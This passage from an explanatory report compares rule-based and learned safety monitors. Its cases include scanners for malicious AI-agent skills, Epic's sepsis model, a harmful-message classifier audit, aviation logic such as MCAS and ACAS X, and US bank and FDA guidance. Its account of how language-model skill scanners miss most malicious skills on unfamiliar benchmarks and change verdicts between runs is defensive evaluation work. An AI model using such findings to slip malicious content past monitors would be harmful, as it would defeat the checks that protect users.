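The learned monitors did much better than most of the rules on skills. On sepsis, the learned score was moderately more accurate over the whole stay but gave fewer early warnings. In *ToolGuardian*, the logic rules tied with the language model. The form of the input may explain part of this difference. *ToolGuardian* gave its judges a prepared list of facts, whereas the skill scanners had to infer what a skill does from its raw text and code. If language models are better mainly at extracting facts, a gate could use one for extraction and use rules for the verdict, as VEPA does. Such a gate would still make systematic errors if the extraction were biased, as it was in Lyu and Rahmani's labeller.

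The rules in these studies made opposite kinds of errors. ClawHub-Mod missed nearly every malicious skill and raised no false alarms, while SIRS missed few sepsis cases but flagged most other patients. Both are fixed and readable, but SIRS has much broader conditions. One rule's high miss rate therefore does not show that rules in general miss many cases.

The skill and sepsis studies are large enough to rank the systems they tested. They do not show how well rules could perform, because the researchers tested existing products and scores, without giving rule writers the same time and data as the builders of the learned monitors. *ToolGuardian* comes closer to an equal comparison but is too small to rank its judges, and the prescription study mostly cannot separate its two parts.

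### Epic's accuracy outside its own tests

Even a large comparison measures accuracy only in the conditions of the test. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of US hospitals, shows how much those conditions can matter. Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

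Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The lowest outside result, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, was 0.47, which is worse than chance. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that a patient had a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

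Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Original version | Second version |
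|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better than the original at every site, and its AUROC roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Poor results for the original are therefore weak evidence against the current model. Epic made this point to the journalist Vaidya in reply to the meta-analysis, and said it already advises customers to test its models locally. But the old results still matter to many patients, because more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original in August 2025, while 95 used the second version.

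Local testing is necessary because the same threshold can catch different shares of cases in different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more cases than Emory does.

The reported accuracy also depends on what the researchers count. The precision of 13% to 26% is the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay. A nurse may want to know whether a patient with a high score will develop sepsis in the next four hours, and the precision for that was only 2% to 4%. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. These were 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the catch rate there from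 60% to about 42%. That may be too harsh, since some of these patients probably arrived with sepsis and no model could have predicted it.

### Test cases unlike those in use

A single catch rate is an average over the kinds of case in the test. If a share sᵢ of dangerous cases is of kind i, and the monitor catches a share cᵢ of that kind, then

overall catch rate = Σ sᵢcᵢ.

The overall rate can therefore change when the mix of cases changes, even if the monitor does not. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports figures on this effect from an audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The audit used 2,332 invented messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. A firm engaged by Tuteliq commissioned and paid for the audit. Tuteliq provided free access and could correct factual errors,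 but it had no editorial control. The audit included no rule-based system, so it does not compare the learned monitor's accuracy with a rule's.

On English text, the service caught 88.6% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. Across all languages, it caught 95.1% of perpetrators' messages and 89.9% of messages from victims of continuing harm, but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports. If half of a platform's harmful cases were bystanders' reports and half came from perpetrators, the service would catch about 79% of them at these rates. Tuzhykov did not test the service's special settings for bystanders' reports, so a platform that used them might do better.

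Language models wrote all the test messages, and the catch rate also depended on which model wrote them. The service caught 93.6% of harmful messages by Anthropic's Claude and 89.5% of those by Google's Gemini, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) by Alibaba's Qwen, which Tuzhykov had included as a check on the other two. The Qwen sample is small, and nobody knows which model's messages are most like those of real users. Changing the language had little effect on the catch rate, which was 92.6% on original Ukrainian text and at least 94% on translated and mixed text. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on original Ukrainian text, higher than on English, but the confidence intervals overlap.

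Skill scanners lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar cases. After their main test, Yang and colleagues tried skill-vetter on a benchmark they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter had caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the main test, but on the new benchmark it missed an average of 109 out of 154 and caught about 29%.

False-alarm rates may not carry over either. On ClawHub, skillspector advises users not to install 45.8% of some 85,000 published skills. In the test, its highest false-alarm rate was 22.2%, in a version that caught 94.2% of malicious skills. If those rates held on the hub, the share b of malicious skills would have to satisfy

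0.942b + 0.222(1 − b) = 0.458,

which gives b ≈ 33%. The rates of the other versions would require an even larger share. An earlier survey of public hubs confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. That survey may have missed many, but hardly a third of all skills, so skillspector almost certainly flags harmless skills more often on the hub than in the test. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues left out skills from public hubs that had a legitimate purpose but risky behaviour, or whose purpose was unclear. Users may want a warning about some of these, so not every extra flag is useless.

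### Test sets with too many dangerous cases

Researchers often make about half of their test cases dangerous so that they can measure the catch rate accurately. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common dangerous cases are, so it looks far better on such a test set than it would in use. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists such balancing among the choices that strongly influence reported performance.

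At a base rate of 0.16%, the best combination in the skill test would have a precision of

(0.93 × 0.0016) / (0.93 × 0.0016 + 0.063 × 0.9984) ≈ 2.3%,

compared with 95.7% on the test set. About 42 of every 43 flagged skills would be harmless. ClawHub-Mod's perfect precision in the test is no guarantee either. Having no false alarms on 591 harmless skills is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and because its catch rate is so low, its precision on the hub could also be as low as 2.3%.

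Tuzhykov calculated similar lower limits for the message service, using the lowest catch rate and the highest false-alarm rate within their confidence intervals:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Payment fraud | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 55.7% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 72.7% | 49.9% |

Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access. The service raised no false alarms on harmless English messages about payments, but the test included too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.2%. These limits may overstate the rate of false alarms in ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov wrote the specification so that most harmless messages would resemble harmful ones.

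### Labels that are themselves uncertain

Accuracy figures are calculated as if every label were correct. When dangerous cases are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make a good monitor look bad. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 10,000 refunds are bad, and that staff label all of these correctly but also mislabel 1% of the other 9,900 as bad. A perfect monitor would flag only the 100 bad refunds, so it would appear to catch 100 of 199, or about half.

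Real labels can be much less reliable than that. One of the collections Yang and colleagues used contained 157 skills from public hubs, all labelled malicious. After reviewing them by hand, the team confirmed 95, relabelled 34 as harmless and left out the rest as risky or unclear. Under the original labels, a scanner that correctly passed those 34 would have received 34 misses.

Sepsis has no single agreed test, so researchers infer it from hospital records. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis the doctors never recognised, that alert would count as a false alarm. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of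 sepsis after hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that this effect was small.

In the prescription study, the label was a pharmacist's decision to intervene. Pharmacists had intervened in 1.1% of the training prescriptions, but those who reviewed the test prescriptions judged that between 2.6% and 12.9% needed intervention. Jeong and colleagues think this gap is partly due to differences in how closely pharmacists review prescriptions. A classifier trained on one hospital's interventions may therefore learn that hospital's habits along with its errors.

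A wrong label distorts the measured accuracy of a rule and a classifier in the same way. But the classifier may also have learned from wrong labels, and will then repeat the error in its verdicts.

### Repeat runs and updates

A learned monitor's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual verdicts change. Yang and colleagues tested the four scanners that use a language model, running each one three times with Qwen3.6. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs on 64.3% of the skills in one collection from public hubs, and skillspector's changed on 57.4%. Even skill-vetter changed its verdict on a third of them. Overall accuracy usually varied little, because new errors roughly replaced old ones. Tuteliq's service was much steadier, changing its decision on 74 of 2,332 cases (3.2%) across three runs.

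A published accuracy figure describes one version of a system, and Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during the audit. Its model card also describes a different model from the one customers use, so even a careful customer could not have relied on the card's figures.

Tuzhykov happened to measure the effect of one update, in which Tuteliq changed the software that prepares the model's input and turns its output into a response. On 443 cases that Tuzhykov sent in exactly the same form before and after the update, the catch rate rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. Pinning the model's weights would not have prevented this, because the update did not change them. Tuteliq gives every release its own identifier, so a customer who logs it can tell when to repeat the tests, instead of noticing only that the service has started to flag more messages.

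## Evidence from aviation: safety logic that worked as written and logic that was replaced

Airliners have carried deterministic safety logic for decades. After a crash, investigators can use the flight recorders to work out which of the logic's conditions were met at each second. In one case, engineers set out to replace readable rules that had been in use for a long time with a computed table.

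### Lufthansa 2904 and the conditions for braking

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died, and the other 68 people on board survived.

The A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which turn engine exhaust forwards, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. The official Polish report, reproduced online by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions for each to work once the pilots had selected it:

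- Spoilers: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both are turning at more than 72 knots.
- Reversers: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.
- Wheel brakes: the wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

Each condition guards against a real danger. Spoilers that open fully in the air remove lift the aircraft needs, and a wheel that brakes before it has spun up can skid and burst its tyre. The danger from reversers became clear in 1991, when one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

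According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of that crash, the industry had thought pilots could control a plane after an in-flight thrust reversal. Airlines had reported more than 100 such reversals without a severe loss of control, and test flights had gone well. But the tests were flown at low speed with the engines idling. The 767's engines sat almost in front of the wing, so at high speed and power the reversed air flowed over the wing and destroyed its lift.

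At Warsaw, the pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The wind had also swung round behind them, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The flight recorder gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance along the runway |
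|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m |
| 15:33:52 | Pilots select full reverse | 1,113 m |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear touches down | 1,525 m |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully open | 1,680 m |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

The aircraft rolled for nine seconds and 755 metres without spoilers or reversers, and the pilots could not override the lockout. The wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

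Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated the forces involved. Leyman had once been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, according to the University of Bielefeld. At 149 knots, the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each, so even a perfectly level landing would have failed the test until the speed dropped to about 143 knots, some four seconds later.

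The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels spun up to 72 knots, but the wheels did not reach that speed. Leyman concludes that the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water. A fast landing on a flooded runway prevented both conditions from being met, even though they look like backups for each other.

This could happen even with working sensors. The left shock absorber really was uncompressed, and the software treated that as a sign that the aircraft was still flying. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the pilots' manual in formal notation and found a related weakness in its wording. The manual says that the spoilers extend at "touch down", but the software relies on whether the sensors detect a touchdown. Ladkin recommends giving each physical condition and its sensor reading separate names, so that a reader can see where they might differ.

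### Assigning the cause and changing the logic

The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said the design of the braking logic and gaps in the manual also affected the crew's actions. The pilots could still have abandoned the landing when they saw the tailwind.

Leyman's calculations support both parts of that finding. On the larger A330 and A340, one main gear and the nose gear are enough to trigger the sequence. If the aircraft had used that logic, with everything else unchanged, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres according to Leyman's table, barely within the 2,800-metre runway. (Leyman's text gives 2,510 metres, but that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) With the original logic, an aircraft flying at the manual's limits for speed and tailwind would have stopped after 2,225 metres.

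Lufthansa's manual also allowed approach speeds close to the limit at which the logic worked. Leyman estimates that limit at 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and the manual allowed pilots to add 20. That left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather, when pilots add speed. An auditor could have read both the manual and the logic without noticing the margin, because it appears in neither.

A case like this shows that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often. The aircraft had made 6,721 flights. Even if these had been a random sample of landings and all had gone well, the 3/n bound would only have placed the overrun rate below about one in 2,240 landings. Investigators also study the landings that go wrong. Nobody knows how often the same conditions kept a spoiler or reverser closed in the air, so the accident is not enough to determine whether the lockout prevented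 more harm than it caused.

Because the conditions were explicit, investigators could compare them with the recorded times and see what had delayed the braking. Within about a month, *Flight International* ran the headline "Actuation delay was crucial at Warsaw", which Ladkin cites. Changing the aircraft took much longer. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa temporarily advised pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces lift near the ground.

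Airbus's lasting change, which it called phased lift dumping, opens the spoilers partway when only one main gear is compressed. This reduces lift, so more weight settles on the wheels and the second shock absorber can compress. CASA's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), an Australian directive, dates Airbus's instructions to January 1995. France's DGAC made the change mandatory in *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) and gave airlines 12 months to comply. The US FAA proposed the same requirement in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997), at an estimated cost of $1,020 per aircraft.

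None of the three directives mentions Warsaw, but all refer to strong crosswinds and contaminated runways, conditions much like those of that landing. Some of the delay may have occurred because it is difficult to loosen a safety condition without recreating the danger it was meant to prevent. For example, if the spoilers open after one wheel touches, the pilots must still be able to climb away.

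The repair did not make the rest of the A320's spoiler logic correct. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus was developing another modification after an A320 on a training flight at Tallinn made an emergency landing. Both engines failed before touchdown, but all seven people on board survived. Investigators found a weakness in how the spoiler computers combine signals when the landing gear bounces.

### MCAS and its single sensor

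The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter the nose's tendency to rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls.

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

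The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could activate repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down four times. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators attributed the loss of control to the single false input.

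Some of MCAS's most dangerous behaviour was intentional. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS was supposed to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. An engineer checking the software against this requirement would have found that it matched.

In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how the aircraft was approved. Their main findings on MCAS concern its requirements and the assumptions behind them, not programming mistakes. Boeing first designed the function for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses to match, and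 nobody adequately validated the assumptions about how pilots would respond. In the documents it submitted to the FAA, Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

One of those assumptions was that pilots would immediately correct an unexpected force on the controls. Boeing allowed three seconds for a response, following FAA guidance, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's investigators, who concluded that the assumptions about pilots and the repeated activations "turned out to be incorrect".

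The analysis also mishandled probabilities. According to the same investigators, whose finding AirInsight reproduced, Boeing treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading from the other as independent events. If each happened once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), both would happen together once in 10 billion hours, rarer than the one in a billion that regulators commonly require for catastrophic failures. That calculation may be right for a system that fails only when both events occur, but MCAS could fail after the false reading alone, which in this example would happen once in 100,000 hours.

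The 737 MAX did have a coding fault in a function other than MCAS. Boeing's requirements called for a warning on every aircraft if the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed this warning only if the airline had bought an optional display, as about 20% had. Boeing found the mismatch in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The Lion Air aircraft lacked the display, so the warning did not appear even though the sensors disagreed by enough to trigger it. Comparing the software with its requirements exposed this fault but could not expose the flaw in MCAS, which was in the requirements themselves.

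The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for approving changes to an existing design. That process handled separate changes well but did not adequately address their combined effects. The team's chair wrote that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

The conditions for activating MCAS fit in one sentence, so a reader could easily have asked what would happen if the sensor was wrong. But people can read a rule only if they have it. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully know about the function.

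Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on how to respond to unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The order left the logic unchanged, and the second crash followed four months later. Identifying a faulty condition quickly saves lives only if someone then changes it or grounds the aircraft. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

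### TCAS II and its lost justifications

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. The US Congress required it after two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, killed 226 people. Large airliners worldwide must now carry such a system. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes the logic as pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a programming language, so engineers outside the project can read and criticise it.

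TCAS estimates how long two aircraft have before they meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. If they are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, they have 5/900 of an hour, or 20 seconds. TCAS also projects how far apart they will be vertically. If both the time and the vertical separation are too small, it predicts the result of a climb and of a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.

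Around this core, engineers added many rules to allow for sensor errors, differences between pilots and encounters with several aircraft. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how engineers simulated a large collection of encounters, studied the ones that went badly, changed the logic by hand and ran the simulations again. After decades of this work by several organisations, the logic contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

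An engineer could read what each of these rules did, but not always why somebody had added it. This made it risky to remove a rule, which might protect against an encounter that everyone had forgotten, or to change the rules around it. When engineers tried to correct one part of the TCAS logic, they caused unexpected effects in other parts. The security rules that accumulated exceptions over nine years had a similar problem, although their public history usually preserved a date and a reason.

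A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, exposed a gap in the published logic. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended as well. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that was obeying it, but the logic did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

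False alarms were a more common problem. In some situations, over 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Across more than four years of monitoring in the United States, 51% of alerts involved aircraft flying by sight and passing with the usual 500 feet of vertical separation. Still, in the later simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to about 9% of what it would have been without any such system.

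### How ACAS X computes its advice

The FAA funded a successor, ACAS X. Engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and assign penalties to the outcomes they want to avoid. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation in the model, so engineers do not write the rules for when to climb or descend.

The model divides an encounter into up to 10 million states, each describing the aircraft's relative positions and speeds. For each combination of state and advice, it gives the probability of every possible next state. It assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert, with extra penalties for reversing an earlier instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

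The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. If J₀(s) is the cost of ending in state s, then the lowest expected cost with k steps left is

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ].

Here a is the advice, c(s, a) is its immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states.

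In an example with invented numbers, a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 10. In state X, with one step left, the chance of a collision is 3% without an alert and 0.5% if the pilot climbs. Not alerting has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, and climbing has one of 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15, so the table records "climb" and a penalty of 15. In state Y, the chance of a collision without an alert is only 0.2%. Not alerting has an expected penalty of 2, so the table records "no alert".

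Now suppose that two steps remain, and that without an alert the aircraft will move to X with a probability of 40% and to Y with a probability of 60%. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 2 = 7.2. An immediate alert would cost at least 10, so the computer waits. ACAS X delays its alert in this way when two aircraft are at almost the same height and may separate by themselves. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the older rules contain nothing like it.

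The full calculation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system uses its sensors once a second to estimate how likely each state is, then looks up the best advice. The table is fixed, so the same series of measurements always gives the same advice. An engineer can look up any entry, but it contains only numbers. To find out why the advice is to climb in one state and not in the next, the engineer has to go back to the model and the penalties used to calculate the table.

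ACAS X is therefore as reproducible as the shop's $500 rule, although nobody can read its table as a set of conditions. It differs from the shop's classifier because people wrote down its penalties and can debate them. An error in the model still leads to systematic errors in the advice. In a simplified version that assumed every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the policy gave no alert in the last five seconds, since an alert would have come too late to help. Real pilots sometimes react faster, so the full model includes a range of delays.

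### Simulations, proofs and certification

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulations:

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near collision | 47% lower |
| All alerts | 40% fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | 56% fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 78% fewer |
| Alerts on approaches to parallel runways | 38% more |

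The last row reflects a gap in the model, which did not explicitly include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose. The table therefore treated many of these approaches as threats. The team could identify the gap without reading the table because the model's assumptions were explicit.

These results come from the developers, who had adjusted the system over six rounds using the same four groups of test data, so they may somewhat overstate its performance. One group consisted of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had raised an alert, which means it cannot reveal unneeded alerts that only ACAS X would give. The other groups included simulated encounters, deliberate blunders by pilots and controllers, and rare situations chosen to be difficult.

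Logic that performs better on average can still give worse advice in some cases. In the 2010 study by Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS prevented a near collision in one simulated encounter where an early version of the optimised logic failed, and the reverse happened in another.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) looked for such failures by proof. They worked out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft safely apart, under precise assumptions about how both will fly, and proved the result with a computer's help. They then compared these safe positions and speeds with the advice from a version of ACAS X still in development, and found cases where the two conflicted. The proof does not cover pilots who break its assumptions, but it let the researchers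 check a table for unsafe advice without having to understand how the table produced it.

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected certification to still rest on extensive simulations and flight tests, as it had for TCAS. But they thought that if engineers could not understand the logic directly, studying the finished product would not be enough, and the safety community would need confidence in the method that generated it. The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, using the new logic with existing TCAS hardware so that any difference in performance would come from the logic alone.

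RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published a joint standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. The FAA later issued a technical standard order, TSO-C219, which lets manufacturers apply for approval of their equipment. The developers designed the airliner version to exchange the same coordination messages as TCAS II, because aircraft using TCAS II's readable rules and aircraft using ACAS X's computed table would have to avoid each other for years.

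## How regulators now treat readable rules

The FAA was willing to approve equipment that runs ACAS X, although nobody can read its table as a set of conditions. Other regulators have to decide how much evidence to ask for when a system's logic is easy to read. US bank regulators and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their guidance on this in 2026. In 2025, the European Commission published its interpretation of which systems count as AI under the EU's AI Act.

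### US banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many loans will go bad. On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 advice on managing the risk that such models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no such theory behind their design or use.

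This exclusion matters because the regulators' advice on validation covers only models. Under that advice, a bank assesses whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compares its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keeps checking its performance as conditions change. The regulators suggest that measures of interpretability can help with the first of these, but they do not offer them as a replacement for outcomes analysis.

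The regulators also exclude generative and agentic AI, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank screens payments with a hand-written threshold, a trained classifier and a language model, the guidance covers only the classifier. The regulators left out both the most readable tool and the least readable one, so their exclusion of rules is not a finding that rules are safe. In a footnote, they tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

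Even for models, the guidance is not enforceable. The regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The previous figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes.

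The boundary can depend on a rule's history. Suppose two banks flag every transfer above $10,000. One took the figure from a regulation, and the other chose it after finding that 99% of its past transfers were smaller. Both rules flag the same transfers and would miss the same crimes, but the exclusion may not apply to the second because the bank used some statistics to design it. Even so, the second rule may be too simple to count as a "complex" method.

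The regulators advise in their guidance that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its outputs with real outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to rules that experts write, even though the regulators' definition of a model leaves most such rules out, because a hand-written threshold may rely on expert judgement alone. An auditor who reads the threshold learns which number the expert chose, but needs outcomes to find out whether it was a good choice.

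### Rule-based money-laundering alerts

US banks must monitor for money laundering and report suspicious activity, and many use fixed rules to decide which transactions their staff should examine. The new definition changes little for the simplest rules. The same three regulators had already written in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) that a stand-alone tool flagging transactions on a single factor, such as a value above a threshold, was probably not a model.

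But some of the 2021 statement's advice applied regardless of that label. The regulators called it prudent to test an automated monitoring system's filters and thresholds periodically, and to have someone independent validate that the system detects suspicious activity. They withdrew the statement in April 2026 and, according to Orrick, did not replace it. The statement was not binding, so its withdrawal removed explicit advice to test thresholds without removing any legal duty to do so.

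Advisers to banks disagree about which anti-money-laundering systems should still be treated as models. Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management* suggests that basic alert thresholds may no longer need the full treatment that models receive. Orman, Fingerson and Leiter (2026), of the accounting firm CLA, expect most anti-money-laundering systems to still count as models because they use statistical formulas. The two views are partly compatible because one system can contain both simple thresholds and statistical scores for alerts and customers.

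PwC's *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026) takes a middle position. It suggests that banks could move fixed monitoring rules out of their formal process for models, but that regulators' expectations about effectiveness would stay the same. Orman and colleagues, drawing partly on discussions with regulators, report that bank examiners would still regard periodic validation of models as sound practice. All three firms sell advice to banks, so none is a disinterested source on how much work the new text requires.

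Measuring effectiveness is hard in this field because banks often don't find out whether a flagged customer was laundering money, as the Federal Reserve and the other regulators acknowledged in 2021. A bank can still estimate what a threshold misses by investigating a random sample of transfers below it. Suppose a bank handles 20,000 transfers a month between $8,000 and $10,000, and investigators examine 300 of them and find six that the bank should have reported. The bank would estimate that it misses 2% of these transfers, or 400 a month. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 4%, or 200 to 800 transfers.

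A different set of rules may create pressure to measure effectiveness. In April 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for anti-money-laundering rules, proposed to focus banks' programmes on effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". FinCEN acknowledges in *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) that the existing programme rules provide no standards for effectiveness. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these changes as proposals.

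It is unclear how much measurement the new rules would require. FinCEN describes an effective programme partly as one with controls "reasonably designed" to ensure compliance, and a bank might try to show that with documents about the design. The proposal keeps independent testing and directs it at effectiveness. But according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, auditors should not substitute subjective judgement for a bank's decisions about programme design. An auditor who merely thinks a $10,000 threshold is too high might have to defer to the bank, but a count of the suspicious transfers that the threshold missed would be harder to dismiss as subjective.

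### Decision support in US medicine

US medical law gives readability a more direct role. Congress decided in 2016 that some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, which takes it out of the FDA's device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
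2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct that decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

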